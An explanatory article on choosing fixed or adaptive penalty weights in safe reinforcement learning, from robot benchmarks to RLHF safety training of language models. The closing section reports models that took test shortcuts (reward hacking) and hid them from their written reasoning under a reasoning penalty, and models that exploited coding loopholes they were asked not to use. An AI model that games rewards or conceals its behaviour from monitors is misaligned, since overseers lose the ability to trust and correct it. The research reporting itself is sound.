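An adaptive weight that starts at zero does not penalize violations at first. In the power-plant study, the agents initially followed demand and broke the temperature limits, and they complied only as the weights grew. These early violations are harmless in a simulator. A fixed penalty applies from the first step, so it has an advantage early in training, provided it is large enough and doesn't stop the agent from learning.

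#### The Minmax penalty in Safety Gym

Nangue Tasse and colleagues provide some evidence for this advantage, although their Minmax penalty is not strictly fixed. They modified a Safety Gym task so that touching a hazard ends the episode, and compared their method with CPO and dual ascent over ten seeds. With a limit of zero, CPO and dual ascent earned high returns but failed about as often as an agent with no constraint. The Minmax agents failed far less often, both during training and at the end, but earned lower returns because they took longer routes.

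The modification may have put dual ascent at a disadvantage. If the first contact with a hazard ends the episode, an episode's cost is at most about 1, whereas it can reach dozens in the original task. A step size that suits an excess of 25 would change the penalty weight very slowly when the excess is below 1.

In the original task, where the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, the Minmax agents still had fewer violations during training than the constrained methods, which now had a limit of 25. But the Minmax agents struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The theory behind their penalty does not cover this setting. A designer who wants as few accidents as possible might accept the lower reward, but a limit of 25 explicitly allows some contact with hazards.

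#### A heavy quadruped

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong compared fixed and adaptive weights on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for speed and was supposed to keep its body within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of level at all times, including during training. They tuned every method's settings by grid search, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons.

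A well-chosen fixed penalty kept the robot within the limit almost all the time, with three violations in 25,000 steps. Two other fixed-weight methods, whose penalties grow sharply near the limit, did not.

The researchers' adaptive method, ROGER, also had almost no violations. It sets the weights from the current tilt instead of accumulating past violations, so it avoids the lag of dual ascent. With a single penalty term, ROGER divides the estimated tilt by the limit and squares the result to get the penalty's weight. The reward's weight is one minus that. At half the limit, the penalty has a weight of 0.25 and the reward 0.75. At the limit, the penalty has all the weight, so speed doesn't count until the robot is safe again. ROGER earned up to 50% more reward than comparable techniques, so its main benefit over a good fixed penalty was probably that the robot moved faster.

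The researchers then used ROGER to train a physical four-legged robot, which learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling. They compared methods only in simulation, so a well-chosen fixed penalty might also have worked on the physical robot. However, finding that penalty by grid search on the robot would have meant many falls.

### What would a fair comparison require?

A fair test needs a serious search for a good fixed weight. Yun and colleagues used fixed weights of 1 and 1,000, and a better compromise might lie between them. This is less of a problem on their tasks, where the aim was to avoid every violation. When the cost limit is above zero, researchers should adjust the weight until the measured cost is close to the limit, then train new agents with that weight so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky seed.

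Both approaches should have the same tuning budget. If the fixed weight gets 25 trials, the adaptive method should get 25 trials of its step size or gains, or the researchers should report each method's performance after one run, five runs and so on. Spoor and colleagues ran a large sweep over the fixed weight and none over the adaptive methods' settings, which favours the fixed weight on final performance and makes the adaptive methods' results more impressive.

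Researchers should also compare returns at similar costs. On Walker2d, dual ascent earned 17% more than the fixed weight, but its cost was 22.6 against a limit of 25, while the fixed weight's cost was only 3.0. Part of the difference in return probably comes from the fixed weight using so little of the allowed cost. Testing several limits helps, because the same increase in cost can raise return a lot on one part of the trade-off curve and hardly at all on another. Spoor and colleagues recommend at least one limit where the curve is steep and one where it is flat, such as 20 and 150 on Circle.

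An adaptive method may also do better because its penalty is larger. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* warns about this in its own comparison with a fixed weight. In three of the five environments, the adaptive weight peaked above the fixed one. In one of these, HalfCheetah, the fixed weight had almost no effect, so the test was close to a comparison with no penalty. A useful control would train new agents with the weight held constant at the average from an adaptive run. If they did as well as the adaptive agents, the benefit came from the size of the penalty and not from adjusting it.

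The number of seeds matters because individual runs vary so much. *CRAX* found that confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and used ten. Researchers should report the share of runs that meet the limit as well as the averages, since that share is the chance that a designer who trains only once gets an acceptable policy.

For training on physical robots, the count of violations should include those from the tuning runs. Suppose a fixed penalty causes 10 falls in its final run, but finding its weight took six other runs that averaged 50 falls each, for a total of 310. An adaptive method that worked the first time would be safer overall even if it caused 100 falls.

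## How are penalty weights chosen when language models are trained for safety?

Developers mostly choose penalty weights by trial and error, as robotics researchers do, or let an adaptive method set them. Training a language model for safety usually involves two weights, one on harmful responses and one on how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. Changing one weight changes the effect of the other. Another trained model usually scores how harmful each response is, and no choice of weight can correct that model's mistakes.

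### Turning human judgements into reward and cost

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the agent is a language model, and an episode is usually one prompt and the model's response. The reward comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the more helpful one. Training adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ so that

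probability that people prefer the first response = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. If it scores two points higher, they should prefer it 88% of the time.

For safety training, developers add a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is. J_r is the average helpfulness score over many prompts and responses, and J_c is the average harm score. As with a robot, developers can either maximise J_r while keeping J_c within a limit, or subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward.

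However, comparisons alone cannot support a limit on average harm, because someone must also decide which score counts as harmless. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes none of its predictions. The change doesn't affect a fixed penalty either, because it lowers the value of every response to that prompt equally.

### Safe RLHF and its fixed-weight rivals

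In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators which of two responses was more harmful and, separately, whether each response was safe. They trained a cost model on both sets of answers, so that unsafe responses should score above zero and safe ones below. They then trained the language model using PPO with an adaptive penalty weight.

The researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. On the test prompts, human evaluators judged 53% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round.

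Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the adaptive method improved on both. They tested no weights between 2 and 5, so their results do not rule out a better fixed weight, and neither do those of the Ant-Circle experiment.

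### The KL coefficient

Safe RLHF also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as most RLHF methods do. With a fixed weight on harm, the full objective is

J_r − λJ_c − β · KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original model's. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the original probability. If the trained model is ten times as likely as the original to give a particular response, the penalty for that response is 2.3β.

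This penalty guards against errors in the scores. The reward and cost models learn from responses that people have judged, and they can be badly wrong about text unlike anything in that data. Without some restraint, the language model can learn to give strange responses that score well but are useless or harmful.

Many developers fix β in advance. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used 0.02. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also used an adaptive version, which raises β when divergence is above a chosen target and lowers it when below. Each update changes β by a tenth of the relative error, up to a maximum of 2%. With a target of 10, β rises by 1% if the measured divergence is 11, and by the maximum 2% if it is 15. The developer still has to choose the target, but it describes how far the model may move and doesn't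 depend on the scale of the reward.

#### How the two weights interact

The best policy for this objective has a simple form. It gives each response a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^((r − λc)/β)

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the original model gives the harmful one 30% of the time. The harmful response scores 1 point higher for helpfulness and has a cost of 1, while the safe one has a cost of 0. With λ = 3, the harmful response scores 2 points lower overall. The trained model gives it 0.8% of the time at β = 0.5, 5.5% at β = 1 and 13.6% at β = 2. To get 5.5% at β = 2, the developer would have to raise λ to 5.

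A developer who increases β to make training more stable may therefore weaken the safety penalty without changing λ. As with an entropy bonus, no finite λ removes the harmful response completely, but a fixed weight can keep harm at an intermediate level. The result also depends on the starting model. If the original model gave the harmful response only 0.1% of the time, the same weights at β = 1 would reduce that to about 0.01%.

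The formula also allows training in two stages. Because the factor e^((r − λc)/β) is the product of e^(r/β) and e^(−λc/β), a developer can train a model for helpfulness first and then train the resulting model for safety, using a KL coefficient of β/λ in the second stage. SACPO, a 2024 method, does this by learning directly from preference data, without PPO. The developer must still choose the safety weight, through the ratio β/λ.

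### A return to fixed weights

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for replacing Safe RLHF's adaptive weight with a constant one. They object that the adaptive method needs continual tuning and guarantees compliance only on average over training.

Their method, CS-RLHF, uses the exact penalty described earlier, with a constant weight κ on any average cost above the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best model for this objective is at least as helpful as the best model within the limit, and that it exceeds the limit by at most ε if κ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible helpfulness score. The best model within the limit has no penalty, so the model that maximizes the objective must be more helpful by at least the size of its own penalty. If scores lie between 0 and R_max, this difference in helpfulness is at most R_max, so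 the penalty is also at most R_max and the excess is at most R_max/κ. If scores can be as low as −R_max, which the theorem allows, the same argument requires a κ twice as large.

This result doesn't require the developer to know the ideal multiplier λ*, but it can require very large weights. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10, keeping the excess below 0.01 takes a κ of 1,000. At κ = 30, the theorem would allow an excess of 0.33 on a cost scale from 0 to 1. Pandit and colleagues chose what they call a moderate weight by trying several values, and their algorithm doesn't use R_max. The "certifiable" part of the method therefore offers little assurance about the models they trained. The theorem also omits the KL penalty they add during training.

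In one ablation, a penalty weight of 30 reportedly kept responses in the safe region but made them less helpful, while a weight that varied between 3 and 10 enforced the limit less strictly. This fits the usual pattern for exact penalties.

#### How much did the fixed weight contribute?

Pandit and colleagues had people compare CS-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's responses to 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Against SACPO, it won 60% on helpfulness but only 52% on harmlessness.

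The difference was much larger on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as fiction or role-play. The researchers counted 106 safe responses from CS-RLHF and 22 from Safe RLHF. However, CS-RLHF's cost model scored these responses, and CS-RLHF had trained against that model. On XSTest, an outside benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, human judges scored the two methods similarly, with 0.92 for CS-RLHF and 0.89 for Safe RLHF.

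In the main comparison, CS-RLHF also has a new cost model as well as a fixed weight, so the result shows that a fixed weight can work in a competitive system, but not that fixing the weight made the system better. Pandit and colleagues stress that, because of jailbreaks, each individual response must be safe, but their limit, like Safe RLHF's, applies to an average over prompts.

### A small penalty for a therapy chatbot

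*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest kind of fixed penalty. It trains a language model to act as a therapist in ten-turn conversations with simulated patients. After each conversation, another language model, the judge, rates the therapist's skills from 0 to 6 on a standard clinical scale and checks for four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or a patient's difficulty with daily functioning.

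The reward adds up nine skill ratings, each divided by 6, and subtracts 0.1 for each safety failure. The highest possible skill score is 9, while all four failures together subtract only 0.4. This weighting is hard to defend because raising one skill by one point on the clinical scale adds 0.17, more than the 0.1 subtracted for ignoring a patient in crisis.

The penalty worked better than that comparison suggests. The average failure rate across the four categories, as scored by the judge model, fell from 0.38 before training to 0.13 afterwards. When Huang and colleagues trained without the penalty, the rate rose slightly, to 0.43. Better therapy skills alone did not improve safety, and a small penalty was enough to change that.

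#### Why could such a small weight work?

The training algorithm, GRPO, probably helps. It generates four conversations for each simulated patient, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all four have a skill score of 5 and one loses 0.1 for a safety failure. The rewards are 5, 5, 5 and 4.9, which rescale to 0.58 for each safe conversation and −1.73 for the unsafe one. A penalty of 1 would give the same rescaled numbers, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty when skill scores are tied.

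The size of the penalty matters when safety and skill conflict. Suppose one of four conversations is unsafe and has a skill score of 5.5, while the other three score 5. A penalty of 0.1 leaves the unsafe conversation with the highest reward, 5.4, so training reinforces it. A penalty of 1 reduces its reward to 4.5, the lowest of the four. The success of 0.1 suggests that the model could often avoid a safety failure without losing much skill. This is plausible for a therapist, because noticing that a patient is in crisis is part of doing the job well.

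Larger weights of 0.2 and 1.0 reportedly destabilised training. Errors by the judge may be one reason. On the safety categories with enough examples to test, it caught an average of 90% of the failures that clinicians identified, but its average F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 0.55. Many of its flags must therefore have been false alarms, and a larger penalty gives each one more influence over training. Huang and colleagues' printed training objective also has no KL term to keep the model close to its original behaviour, although it does limit the size of each update.

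Clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating found a smaller improvement than the judge did. In their ratings, the average failure rate fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The model still failed to address a crisis in about 20% of conversations, down from 50%, and failures to address abuse stayed at 20%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 conversations per version. The objective set no limit on missed crises, so the developer has to decide after training how many are acceptable, and one in five would surely be too many for a real therapy service.

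### What no weight can repair

The penalty weight λ only scales the cost signal, so no positive weight can correct a cost model that ranks responses wrongly. If the model assigns a cost of 0.8 to a harmless response and 0.2 to a harmful one, the harmless response always receives the larger penalty. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the difference between the penalties from 0.6 to 6.

Pandit and colleagues found errors of this kind in Safe RLHF's cost model. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the response suggested calling a locksmith or waiting, and the cost model scored it at 0.80, well into the unsafe range. The model also gave 0.70 to a refusal to help someone obtain sensitive government data, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Training against such scores teaches a language model to avoid certain words, including words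 it needs for refusals.

Part of the problem comes from learning cost through comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless responses, they must still mark one as more harmful, and training raises that response's cost score. Safe RLHF's separate safety labels are meant to keep the score below zero, but comparisons soon outnumber labels, since five responses have five labels and ten possible pairs. Pandit and colleagues construct a five-response example in which a safe response receives an unsafe score.

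The CS-RLHF cost model learns only from labels on 2,500 prompt–response pairs. It scored the locksmith response at 0.05. Both cost models then assessed CS-RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. The new one marked 898 as safe, and human experts agreed on 842 of those. The old one marked only 230 as safe, and the experts agreed on 217. The old model was just as reliable when it called a response safe, but it flagged far too many safe responses as unsafe. A developer whose language model became unhelpful as a result might think the penalty weight was too high and lower it, which would also weaken the penalty on harmful responses.

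Labels also involve judgement. Pandit and colleagues count any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so a clear explanation of lock-picking is labelled unsafe even for a novelist or a trainee locksmith. People can reasonably disagree about this rule, and changing κ would not resolve the disagreement.

#### Do constraints only move the problem?

These cases bear on the earlier criticism that a constraint only moves the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn costs from human data too, and they expect that separating "do"s from "don't"s will make learning easier. They regard this separation as a structure that most safety problems share, and algorithms that exploit a problem's structure usually need less data because they search a smaller and more useful set of solutions.

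Safe RLHF put the first part of that reply into practice, and the results support both sides, since developers can learn a cost from human judgements but the learned cost can measure the wrong thing. Giving harm its own model helped with the repair, because Pandit and colleagues could test that model separately, find that it reacted to keywords and replace it without changing how the reward model defined helpfulness. The same fault would have been harder to find in a single network that scored overall quality.

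#### Penalising the evidence

A penalty can also go wrong by covering the wrong part of the model's output. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by exploiting a flaw in a test.

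Google's safety card for the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

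If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model did not mention would have increased from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

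A larger weight would probably have made this worse by giving the model a stronger incentive to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. The remedy is to apply the penalty only to the solution. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Exposure of this kind does not always do measurable damage. OpenAI found that some of the models grading its training runs could read the reasoning of the models they graded. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the reasoning harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. A grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise it, so the pressure may have been much weaker than in Google's run.

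The KL coefficient may create a similar pressure, since it usually covers the reasoning as well as the answer. The original model seldom writes about exploiting a test, so a trained model that discusses its shortcuts diverges further from the original than one that takes them without mentioning them. In a preliminary experiment, researchers told open models about loopholes in a coding task and asked the models not to exploit them. A model trained with a KL penalty and one trained without it both learned to exploit the loopholes, but only the model without the penalty produced reasoning that matched its behaviour. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that developers who set β should check its effects on the reasoning and the answers separately.
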